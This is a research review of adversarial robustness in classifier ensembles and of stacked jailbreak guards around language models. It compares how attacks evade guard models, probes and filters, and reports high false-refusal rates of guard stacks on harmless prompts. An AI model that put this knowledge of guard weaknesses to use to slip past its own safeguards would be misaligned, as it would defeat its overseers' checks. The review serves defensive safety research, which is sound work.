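*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on this possibility. It puts weights on combinations of an original input, a particular change to that input and a wrong label. Whatever the weights, some available classifier has to do slightly better than chance. The weights specify the changes before the learner chooses a classifier, so no classifier has to withstand all the changes at once. In the example with three classifiers, at least one always has a weighted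 error of a third or less.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for their method to reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, and that no other boosting method could guarantee that accuracy under a weaker condition. Abernethy and colleagues' condition is strictly stronger. The ideal ensemble maximizes the smallest margin, now measured across all the original examples and all permitted changes to them.

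To find this ensemble, the method gives more weight to changes that beat the current members, then trains a new classifier on the weighted changes. This is the closest counterpart in theory to training on the attacks that got past earlier classifiers. But the guarantee is weak for a small ensemble. The possible shortfall in the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds but grows with the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the bound would need millions of rounds to become useful. Zhang and colleagues used five rounds in their experiments.

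### Two networks and a random draw

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) analyses a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to change each input. The attacker incurs a small penalty for every input changed, or for the size of the changes. Pinot and colleagues prove that, with two labels and fixed choices on both sides, one side can always do better by changing its choice.

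The attacker's best reply to a classifier is to change only the inputs close enough to the boundary between labels to be moved across it. When the attacker is penalized per input changed, this removes one label's inputs from a strip beside the boundary. The defender then does better by giving that strip the other label, but this moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. A stack of classifiers with a fixed combination rule is a single classifier in this game, so adding members doesn't make the outcome stable. However, the theorem does not establish how successful each new attack will be, and repeated retraining may still lower the error.

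Pinot and colleagues propose that the defender choose at random between two classifiers for each input. The second should be the best reply to the strongest attack on the first. They prove that a suitable mixture has a strictly better worst case than the first classifier alone. The proof requires that both sides play exact best replies, that the attacker does not randomise, and that the first classifier has enough weight in the mixture. The score also includes a penalty on the attacker.

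To approximate this, they adversarially trained one network, generated attacks against it, and trained a second network on those attacks in the ordinary way. They used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2. When the network is chosen at random, robust accuracy is the average chance of a correct answer against an attacker who picks the change to the input before knowing which network will run.

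On CIFAR-10, they reported an accuracy under attack of 0.55 for the pair, compared with 0.42 for one adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only two or three percentage points. Their attack had access to both networks and the exact probabilities, and it searched for changes that raised the average loss, so it appeared to be a proper adaptive test.

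### A better attack reverses the result

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the test can miss attacks that work. Its search follows the average loss, and they proved that for linear classifiers this is equivalent to attacking a classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

For example, suppose an image is 0.8 from the boundary of each of two classifiers, the boundaries are at right angles, and the attacker can move the image a distance of 1. Moving it straight towards either boundary fools that classifier, so a classifier drawn at random would label the image correctly only half the time. But an attack that follows the average loss moves the image diagonally. It covers only 0.71 in each direction and crosses neither boundary, so the test would record the image as perfectly safe.

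Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most often. At each step, it computes the shortest change that fools the current classifier and combines it with the change found so far. It keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers, if every member is right on an input and some permitted change would lower the ensemble's accuracy, ARC always finds such a change.

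They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of network, again limiting the change to each colour value to 8.

| Network | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, earlier attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
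| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

The pair looked 9 to 15 percentage points more robust than one network under the earlier attack, but was 3 to 6 points less robust under ARC. The same reversal occurred on three other image datasets. The best policy was to use only the first network. Zhang and colleagues independently found that the defence could be defeated.

A longer search had exposed the weakness of Pang and colleagues' ensemble, but it would not have helped here. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave the earlier attack random starting points and ten attempts per image, the measured accuracy of the ResNet-20 pair rose from 61.1% to 63.0%. The attack kept the attempt with the highest average loss, which was the wrong quantity to maximise.

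Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses by a method called DVERGE. Each network withstood about 87% of attacks built against another, but almost none built against itself. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under the earlier attack and 14.9% under ARC. At 14.9%, more than two and a half of the three networks, on average, misclassified each altered image.

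### When a random draw helps

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) shows exactly when choosing at random between two classifiers helps. It sorts the inputs by what an attacker can do to each one.

| What the attacker can do | Chance of a wrong answer with equal draws |
|---|---|
| Fool both classifiers with one change | 1 |
| Fool either classifier, but not both with one change | ½ |
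| Fool only the first | ½ |
| Fool only the second | ½ |
| Fool neither | 0 |

Let r₁ and r₂ be the two classifiers' robust errors, and let s be the share of inputs in the second row. A random draw between the classifiers beats the better one alone if and only if s is greater than the difference between r₁ and r₂. The best draw then picks each classifier with equal probability and has a robust error of ½(r₁ + r₂ − s). For example, if both classifiers have a robust error of 50% and s is 10%, the best draw has a robust error of 45%.

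The benefit therefore requires two classifiers that are about equally robust and that an attacker cannot fool with the same change. Pinot and colleagues' pair failed the first requirement. The second network had learned from attacks on the first but had no protection against attacks on itself, and Dbouk and Shanbhag put its robust error at 100%. With the first network's robust error at 58%, s would have to be above 42% for any benefit, which is nearly three-quarters of the images on which the attacker could fool the first network.

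Simple arithmetic would also have cast doubt on the originally reported robust accuracy of 55%. On the 42% of images where the first network was robust, the attacker could still fool the second, so the pair was right at most 80% of the time. On the other 58%, the attacker could fool the first network, so the pair was right at most 20% of the time. The pair's robust accuracy therefore could not exceed 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 45%.

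For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that choosing a member at random never gives a higher robust error than the worst member has. The lowest error this could reach is calculated by sorting the members from most to least robust, dividing the first error by 1, the second by 2, and so on, and taking the smallest result. Five classifiers that each have a robust error of 58% could in principle reach 11.6%. This would require that no single change to an input fool two of them, but in practice attacks that fool one network often fool others.

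These conditions apply only when one classifier is picked at random for each input, so a weak second classifier sometimes decides alone. When either classifier can veto an input, a weak second one can still reduce misses if no single change to the input gets past both.

### Gains that survived a stronger attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a boosting method called BARRE. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole random ensemble, including itself. As the new network changes, the training procedure searches for new attacks and periodically recalculates how often to use each member.

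They compared BARRE with networks from Zhang and colleagues' margin boosting and with networks adversarially trained separately from different random starts. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC. Each ensemble has five members, or four for ResNet-18, and uses one at random.

| Network | One network | Trained separately | Margin boosting | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 47.4% |
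| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 51.8% | 52.1% |

BARRE improved on one network by 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points, but training the networks separately gave at least 70% of that improvement. Training on attacks against the other members added only 0.3 to 1.6 points, and 0.2 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. The smallest gains could be chance, since the sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point. For MobileNetV1, the margin-boosted networks did worse than separately trained ones, although margin boosting is meant for ensembles that average their networks' scores, not ones that pick a network at random.

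Zhang and colleagues tested margin boosting as intended, combining the scores of five ResNet-18 networks. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.9% with one network to 53.0%, 53.6%, 54.3% and 54.4% as they added the other four. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 81.3% to 86.2%. Abernethy and colleagues' method reached 53.3% robust accuracy with five networks, but adding the second network lowered it by almost a percentage point before the later ones raised it.

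Dbouk and Shanbhag later attacked margin-boosted ResNet-18 ensembles with ARC. Averaging raised robust accuracy from 48.7% for one network to 52.2% for three, and a fourth added nothing. The gain from margin boosting therefore persisted under a different attack. A BARRE ensemble of four was almost exactly as robust and needed a quarter of the computing, because it ran one network per image.

It is less clear whether a sequence of networks is better than one larger network. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the boosted ensemble reached 54.4%, compared with 52.3% for a much deeper network and 51.7% for five ResNet-18 networks trained together as one model. But joint training often works badly even without an attacker, so the comparison with the jointly trained model is a weak test. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that adversarially training larger single networks can match margin boosting in robustness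 with similar compute. A developer would have to compare the two approaches using the same amount of compute.

The successful methods, unlike Pinot and colleagues' procedure, also train each new network on attacks against itself. Zhang and colleagues found that this made training faster and more stable, although their theory requires only attacks on the earlier members. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider it crucial, because otherwise the new network may have no robustness of its own. This approach requires searching for attacks throughout training. A fixed collection of attacks that beat the earlier classifiers is not enough, because none of them was designed to beat the new one.

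## Do guards around language models fail together?

The potential benefit of training a guard on the others' misses depends partly on how many misses the existing guards share. Alotaibi and Ahmed made the most detailed measurements, testing seven safeguards around a small language model. They argue that "failing together" has three meanings, and they found a different answer for each.

### Requests, prompts and whole stacks

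Suppose an attacker wants the answer to one harmful request and faces two safeguards, a filter that blocks strange-looking text and a guard that judges meaning. The attacker finds a fluent prompt that passes the filter and a garbled one that passes the guard. Each safeguard has failed on that request, but neither prompt gets through the stack if the guard blocks the fluent one and the filter blocks the garbled one. A third prompt might still pass both, and the only way to find out is to attack them together.

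| Measurement | What each safeguard faces | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| By request | A prompt designed to beat that safeguard | Whether attackers can get the same harmful answers past each one |
| By prompt | The same prompt as every other safeguard | Whether safeguards fail on the same input |
| Whole stack | A prompt designed to beat all of them | How often attacks get through |

The formula for the joint miss rate of two guards uses the prompt-level correlation. Attacking safeguards one at a time gives the request-level correlation, which can be higher or lower. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version of their work confused the two.

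### The experiment

The stack had seven members:

- A likelihood filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable.
- A token-anomaly statistic looks for odd text without using any model.
- A guard model with 8 billion parameters classifies both prompts and answers.
- Two linear probes read the protected model's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer.
- A refusal-priming prompt instructs the protected model to be careful.
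- A perturbation aggregator makes four copies of the prompt with some characters swapped, collects an answer to each, and returns one from the majority (refusals or compliant answers).

The last two never block anything themselves. They change what the model writes.

The protected model in the main experiment was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because safeguards have to fail sometimes before anyone can measure whether they fail together. They then repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily.

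An automated search looked for prompts that would get answers to 100 harmful requests. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced, and the search ran three times against each one with different random choices. A language model graded the answers.

Two controls help to interpret the correlations. The search also ran three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, to show how closely two runs agree when neither faces a safeguard. The analysis also separated the difficulty of each request from the effect of the safeguards, because some harmful answers are easier to draw out than others, which makes any two safeguards look alike.

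### Attacking each safeguard separately

The middle column of the table gives the attack success rate against each safeguard alone. The last column shows how often each safeguard left the model's own answer unchanged when all of them faced the same 800 attack prompts.

| Safeguard | Attack success | Answers left unchanged, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 800 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 3 |
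| Early-layer probe | 75% | 800 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 793 |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 770 |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 800 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 0 |
| Guard model | 3% | 14 |

Only the guard model greatly reduced attack success. The aggregator reduced it slightly, and the results for the other five safeguards were within the margin of error of having no safeguard.

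Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlation by request ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. In the control, two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620. Five pairs exceeded that average, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 range of the three estimates behind it. No pair's overlap could therefore be distinguished from the attack succeeding on the same requests twice.

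This does not mean that the safeguards fail independently, because independent failures would give a correlation near zero. Two searches against the same safeguard agreed at only 0.42 to 0.65, so even two identical safeguards would score only about as high as the control. The result is therefore compatible with complete overlap, and we would expect overlap when most of the searches were in effect attacking an unprotected model.

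Most of the correlation came from differences in how difficult the requests were. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant how often each request had succeeded without any safeguard, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Under a second method, which estimates a difficulty for every request, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs predicts this kind of joint failure. On Llama-2, difficulty accounted for only 34% under the first method, so the share depends on the protected model.

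### Giving every safeguard the same prompts

The 800 shared prompts were the final results of eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model. Four of the seven safeguards changed almost nothing. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked no prompts, so their correlation with each other was exactly 1. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model, so their correlation with each other is not evidence of a shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison.

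With the guard model excluded, prompts found by attacking one safeguard succeeded 71.7% of the time against that safeguard and 69.5% of the time against the others. Most of the defences gave the search for prompts nothing to adapt to, so the similar rates are not good evidence that attacks transfer between defences, though researchers often read such figures that way. The figures come from a single run, so nobody knows how much they would vary between runs.

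The middle-layer probe shows how much a safeguard's value depends on the attacker. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 prompts that the search produced against it. Anthropic found that a probe and a text classifier complement each other, but it used recorded attacks that nobody had aimed at the probe.

A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the pattern of successful attacks barely changed because nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed without the probe.

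### Attacking the whole stack

A developer who has tested safeguards one at a time might predict that a stack will fail only on the requests where every safeguard failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of attacking whole stacks directly.

| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
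| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The seven-member stack failed too rarely to test the prediction. In the other five stacks, attacks succeeded 7 to 10 percentage points more often than predicted. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack lowered attack success to 57.3%, from 64.7% for its best member alone, but the predicted rate was 47.3%.

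Separate tests made the stacks look safer than they were. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the members, but luck in the search could account for much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. Applied to two safeguards that do nothing, the prediction would be 67% when the true figure is 74%, because it counts a request as protected whenever either search failed. That seven-point gap is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs. With six runs, at least one is more likely to fail, and the urn model that Lim and Durrant use for voting would put the prediction near 56%.

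Interactions are easier to see in false refusals, where no search is involved. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with the 60 predicted from separate tests, and 23 of those 83 were prompts that no member refused on its own. On another 400 harmless prompts, chosen to resemble harmful ones, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, and the stack refused all but two.

The guard model alone reduced attack success to 3%, with a false-refusal rate of 26%. Adding the six other safeguards lowered attack success by less than a percentage point, which could be chance, and more than tripled the false refusals. Vicuna with no safeguards refused 8% of the same harmless prompts.

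On Llama-2, attacks got past the six-member stack on 6.3% of requests, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests. With the refusal-priming prompt alone, 5.3% got through. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless prompt. Llama-2 had already refused half of the first set on its own.

### A second kind of attack

All of these figures come from one search method. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried an attack in which a language model reads the reply and revises its own prompt. This attack used a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. As expected with so many fewer prompts, it did far worse against six of the safeguards, succeeding 7% to 24% of the time.

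The second attack did better against the guard model. Across 300 combinations of request and run, the guard missed the first attack on nine (3%) and the second on 58 (19%), and only three combinations were in both groups. A developer could have learned very little from the guard's misses on the first attack about what the second would get through.

The correlations by request led to the same conclusion as before. Two runs of the second attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.296, and only one pair exceeded this, by 0.030.

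Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a diversity figure describes one combination of stack, attacker and protected model, and means little unless all three are specified. Other tests also show that guards perform very differently on different sets of attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which covers ten guard models, reports a gap of 57 percentage points between performance on public benchmark prompts and on unseen prompts.

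### Why correlation fails for a strong guard

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. These low values are not evidence of diversity, because when a guard misses only three attacks in 100, the correlation depends on which three it misses.

Suppose the second safeguard misses 74 of the same 100 attacks. The correlation then has only four possible values.

| Guard's misses that the second safeguard also misses | Correlation |
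|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 2 of 3 | −0.03 |
| 1 of 3 | −0.16 |
| 0 of 3 | −0.30 |

Even if the second safeguard catches nothing that the guard misses, the correlation is only 0.10. One attack more or less changes it by 0.13. If the guard missed nothing, its column would not vary, and the correlation would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

On Llama-2, even repeated runs of the same guard did not correlate reliably with each other. The three pairwise correlations were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. The guard would produce these values if it missed one attack in each of two runs and two in the third, with the 0.704 coming from a single attack missed in both the third run and one of the others.

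This kind of analysis is therefore most informative when safeguards are weak, and Alotaibi and Ahmed leave the case of strong safeguards as an open problem. A developer can still count the attacks that every safeguard misses, but even if none of 300 independent attacks gets through, the true success rate could be about 1%. The 300 attempts on Llama-2 reused the same 100 requests, which makes the estimate even less certain.

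### How far the experiment reaches

Both protected models are small and several years old, and each attack covered only a single exchange rather than a conversation. Each attack also used one fixed method, whereas a person could switch methods.

The stack contained only one effective guard, which is a more serious gap for this report's question. The experiment shows that weak safeguards add little to a strong one, but not whether two strong guards would miss the same attacks or whether training one on the other's misses would help.

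The grading was also unreliable. The main grader changed its verdict 4.7% of the time when given the same answer twice. It agreed with a second grader on 78% to 87% of a sample of answers, which is fair to moderate agreement after correcting for chance. An author also labelled 618 answers, most of them hard cases, and judged 494 harmful. The grader had flagged only 69% of those. Errors of this size cannot explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could affect the comparisons among the six weaker safeguards. When the author's labels replaced the grader's, no pair exceeded the control.

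### Guards combined against fixed attacks

Stacks with several capable guards have done better, though in tests where the attacker did not adapt to the guards. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, combined guards under a veto rule and tested them against five attacks that had succeeded against models without guards. The table shows the share of the original attack success that remained, averaged over the attacks. The last column multiplies the individual guards' figures to give the share expected if the guards failed independently.

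| Guards | Attack success remaining | If failures multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard on prompts | 20.1% | – |
| With PromptGuard added | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| With a third, 20-billion-parameter guard added | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| WildGuard on answers | 29.2% | – |
| With LlamaGuard added | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| With GuardReasoner added as well | 13.3% | 3.2% |

Each added guard helped, but less than it would have if the guards failed independently, and the third answer guard helped much less. This comparison is rough because it multiplies averages and because an attack counted as successful if any of several attempts worked.

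Luo and Han then tried some of their combinations on newer models. With GPT-5.4 mini, two guards cut attack success by 90.4% and refused 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts. Four guards cut it by 92.3% and refused 8%. Adding the second pair helped more on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the reduction rose from 84.8% to 96.1% with a similar increase in refusals. They acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that target particular defences, because they chose their attacks using unguarded models.

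Averaging scores has produced smaller gains. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested combinations of five language models as judges of incoming prompts. Their test set had 770 harmless prompts, taken from Singapore's public-service chatbots, and 159 attacks. An automated process had developed the attacks against chatbots, not the judges, and the attacks did not change during testing.

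Each combination used a weighted average of the judges' scores. The weights and a threshold were chosen on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A combination counted as an improvement if it beat the best smaller combination of the same judges.

| Judges | Combinations that improved | Best F1 score |
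|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.880 |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.899 |

The largest gain from adding a second judge was 0.024, when GPT-5 mini joined Claude Haiku 4.5. With only 159 attacks, one more correct decision raises the score by about 0.003, so this gain amounts to roughly seven prompts. The gains from a third judge amount to one or two prompts at most. Le and colleagues also point to a weaker judge that improved a pair when a stronger one made it worse. The improvement was 0.0025, less than the effect of a single prompt, which is too small to be a good example of useful diversity.

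Some of the losses may come from fitting the weights. If the fitting procedure could give an unhelpful judge almost no weight, adding that judge should do little harm. A combination that does worse on held-out prompts may have weights that suited the prompts used for fitting better.

### Mixed judges against identical ones

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used three small language models from different families as judges and took their majority vote. It tested all 20 trios from a pool of six models and compared them with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which could differ only through random sampling. All the judges saw the same stored answers to 5,000 prompts, so nobody adapted an attack to them.

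The table gives the median mixed trio first and the three identical judges second.

| Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% against 49.6% | 3.5% against 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% against 51.4% | 4.7% against 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% against 30.6% | 2.9% against 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% against 37.9% | 10.8% against 4.8% |
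| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% against 36.6% | 12.9% against 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the two GLM models, where a larger share of the mixed trios' flags were correct (52.5% against 43.6% for GLM-4-9B). But in every row, the group that caught more harmful answers also flagged more harmless ones. The mixed trios may therefore have made a different trade-off between missing harmful answers and flagging harmless ones, rather than judging more accurately. A fairer test would compare both groups at the same false-refusal rate and include identical trios of each model in the pool, since Llama may be an unusually cautious or lenient judge.

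Answers flagged by more judges were more likely to be harmful, and the likelihood rose sharply between one flag and two. Chen and colleagues suggest logging answers with one flag and sending those with two to a stronger reviewer. Letting any one judge veto an answer would block all of them, including the many that a single judge had flagged by mistake.

The labels for harm came from a larger language model. Its labels matched another model's on 99 of 100 sampled answers, but it had labelled only nine of them harmful, so the check is weak evidence of how reliable the labels are for harmful answers, which matter most.

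### Where shared errors come from

Language models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.39. For k judges, the equivalent number of independent ones is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

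which comes to 2.18 for this panel. At the same correlation, it could never exceed 2.6, however many judges joined. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best judge 71.8%.

That calculation applies to voting, but a veto can still help when judges' errors are this strongly correlated. Each judge was wrong on about a third of the questions, but all nine were wrong together on only 5.1%. If the questions were attacks and any judge could block one, the stack would miss 5.1% of them, compared with 28% for the best single judge. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000. The veto would also refuse every harmless request that any of the nine judges wrongly flagged.

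Difficulty explained much less here than in the jailbreak experiment. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each question, and it accounted for at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. People and language models may find different questions hard, in which case human disagreement would miss much of the difficulty the judges share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

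Those two studies used general tasks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found that the training run itself affects which ones work. They gave safety training to each of 75 small pretrained models in two separate runs, then tested the 150 resulting models on about 3,200 fixed jailbreak prompts.

| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts that beat them |
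|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

These results are for the models' own refusals, not a guard's decisions. But many guards are language models with further training, so two guards built on the same pretrained model may share more misses than two built on separately pretrained models. Changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference.

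Even at the lower correlations, many attacks that work on one model would also work on another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a second model, trained separately on the same data, where they worked 93% as often as on the first. A developer might therefore measure a clear drop in correlation and still find that the strongest attacks beat both models.

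Guards can also share a weakness because of their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found such a weakness in several guards whose training data had the same imbalance. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers largely lacked it. This supports training guards on different data, at least when the developer knows what the first guard's data left out.

Some attacks weaken even guards that otherwise make different errors. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models, some of which block far too much while others miss far too much. Attacks that disguise the text of a request reduced the guards' accuracy more than any other family of attacks tested, and made even leading guards unreliable.

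## What should be expected from guards trained on each other's misses?

When a new guard is trained on the attacks that beat the current stack, some results are certain because they follow from how a veto works. Others depend on what attackers do next and how much a guard can learn from a small set of examples.

| Prediction | Status |
|---|---|
| A new guard cannot add misses if the existing guards and their thresholds stay fixed | Proved |
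| A fixed limit on false refusals can let old attacks through again | Proved possible, but nobody has measured how often |
| A stack can protect a request even if attackers can evade each guard separately | Proved |
| The new guard has few misses to learn from, and they reflect the habits of whoever found them | Supported |
| Wrong labels make up a growing share of the apparent misses | Supported |
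| Old misses stop representing the attacker, so the developer needs new ones found against the whole stack | Supported for image classifiers, conjectured for guards |

Several studies have updated guards on attacks or mistakes found after training. None adds a second guard under a veto, so they only partly test these predictions.

### Adding a guard without losing ground

When any guard can veto an exchange, an attack gets through only if every guard passes it. If the developer adds a guard and changes nothing else, any attack that gets past the larger stack would also have gotten past the smaller one. The new guard therefore cannot add misses, however poorly it is trained, even against adaptive attackers. For the same reason, it cannot remove false refusals, and it may add some. The proof covers only guards that block or pass an exchange, not safeguards that rewrite the prompt.

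Retraining a single guard offers no such guarantee, because the guard may forget attacks it used to catch. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in a guard built on GPT-2, a small language model. The guard detects prompts that look unlike its training data and trains on them one at a time. The test covered ten known ways to disguise a harmful request, such as Base64 encoding or translation into Zulu, with about 50 prompts of each kind for training and 50 for testing.

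The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates. It then blocked at least 90% of the test prompts for every attack, and all of them for most attacks. On 954 ordinary prompts, its F1 score stayed at about 85% when the updates changed only a small set of added weights, but was 80% when they changed every weight.

These scores are a weak measure of false refusals. Of the ordinary prompts, 640 were unsafe and 314 were safe. If F1 is calculated for the unsafe prompts, as is usual, a guard that blocked everything would score 80.3%. The updates contained only jailbreaks, so they never penalised the guard for blocking safe prompts. No test included harmless text in Base64 or Zulu, so the guard may have learned to block anything in Base64 or Zulu, harmful or not.

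Yang and colleagues also trained one guard on all ten attacks in turn, and it blocked every test prompt. But they tested each attack straight after the guard had trained on it, so the result doesn't show whether the guard could still catch the first attack after learning the tenth.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a guard that reads a model's answers. They relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. The guard's false-positive rate halved, but the share of harmful answers it caught fell by 17 percentage points because it began to treat whole topics as safe. They now pair each safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt. A guard trained on misses probably needs such pairs too, or it may make the opposite mistake and learn to block whole topics.

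### How a fixed budget can reopen old gaps

The guarantee against new misses no longer holds if the developer has to keep the false refusal rate constant. Suppose the first guard refuses 1% of harmless exchanges, the most the developer allows, and misses 500 of 10,000 known attacks. A second guard trained on those 500 catches 400 of them but refuses another 0.5% of harmless exchanges. To get back to 1%, the developer raises the first guard's threshold until it refuses only 0.5%.

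The first guard now misses some attacks it used to catch. The second guard never trained on these attacks, so suppose it catches only 30% of them.

| First guard's misses | Newly missed by the first guard | Of these, missed by both | Total missed by the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (threshold unchanged, 1.5% false refusals) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 900 | 400 | 280 | 380 |
| 1,200 | 700 | 490 | 590 |

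In the last row, the two guards together miss more attacks than the first guard did alone. The two totals are equal when the first guard newly misses about 571 attacks. Even in the middle row, where the total falls, 280 old attacks work again. Attackers may already have shared those techniques, which could make them easier to use than the ones the new guard blocks.

It is better to raise the first guard's threshold before collecting its misses. In the last row, the second guard would then train on all 1,200 misses. If it still caught 80% of the attacks it trained on, at the same rate of false refusals, the stack would miss 240 attacks instead of 590.

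### Which misses to collect

A stack is safe on a request if one guard blocks every version of it (request 1 below), or if every version that gets past one guard is blocked by another (request 2).

| Request | Versions that beat guard A | Versions that beat guard B | Versions that beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Cipher, role-play | None |
| 2 | Cipher | Role-play | None |
| 3 | Cipher, translation | Role-play, translation | Translation |

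What a third guard would learn from depends on the rule for collecting misses:

- Collecting whatever beats guard A gives the cipher versions of requests 2 and 3 and the translation of request 3. Guard B already blocks both cipher versions.
- Collecting every request on which attackers can beat each guard, with different versions if necessary, gives requests 2 and 3. β-RoBoost uses this rule for image classifiers.
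- Collecting only the versions that beat the whole stack gives the translation of request 3.

The last rule wastes the least training because every example it collects exposes a real gap in the stack, but it depends on a thorough search. Request 2, for example, may look safe only because nobody has tried translating it.

Missed versions may be one reason attacks on Alotaibi and Ahmed's whole stacks succeeded more often than expected from separate tests. A developer could therefore search harder on requests like request 2, where every guard has a known weakness, before training a guard on those requests.

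### Few misses, from few attackers

The more attacks a guard catches, the fewer it leaves for training the next one. If the first guard catches 95% of 10,000 known attacks, the second has 500 to learn from. If the second catches 80% of those, a third has 100.

The 500 misses may also be much less varied than 500 independent prompts would be. Suppose they come from ten techniques, with 50 prompts each, and the prompts for one technique nearly always succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.9. Under the formula Kohli used for correlated judges, 50 such prompts are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The 500 misses are then equivalent to about 11 independent prompts for estimating how the new guard will do on other techniques.

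Developers can generate more examples from the ones they have. In an early study, *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) did this for six jailbreak strategies. They gave a language model one successful example of each strategy and had it write up to 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned an existing guard on these and an equal number of harmless prompts, and reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

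With one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies. It fell by 93.6% on altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a Caesar cipher, so the share of successful attacks that remained was 16 times as high. Refusals of ordinary requests rose slightly despite the new threshold.
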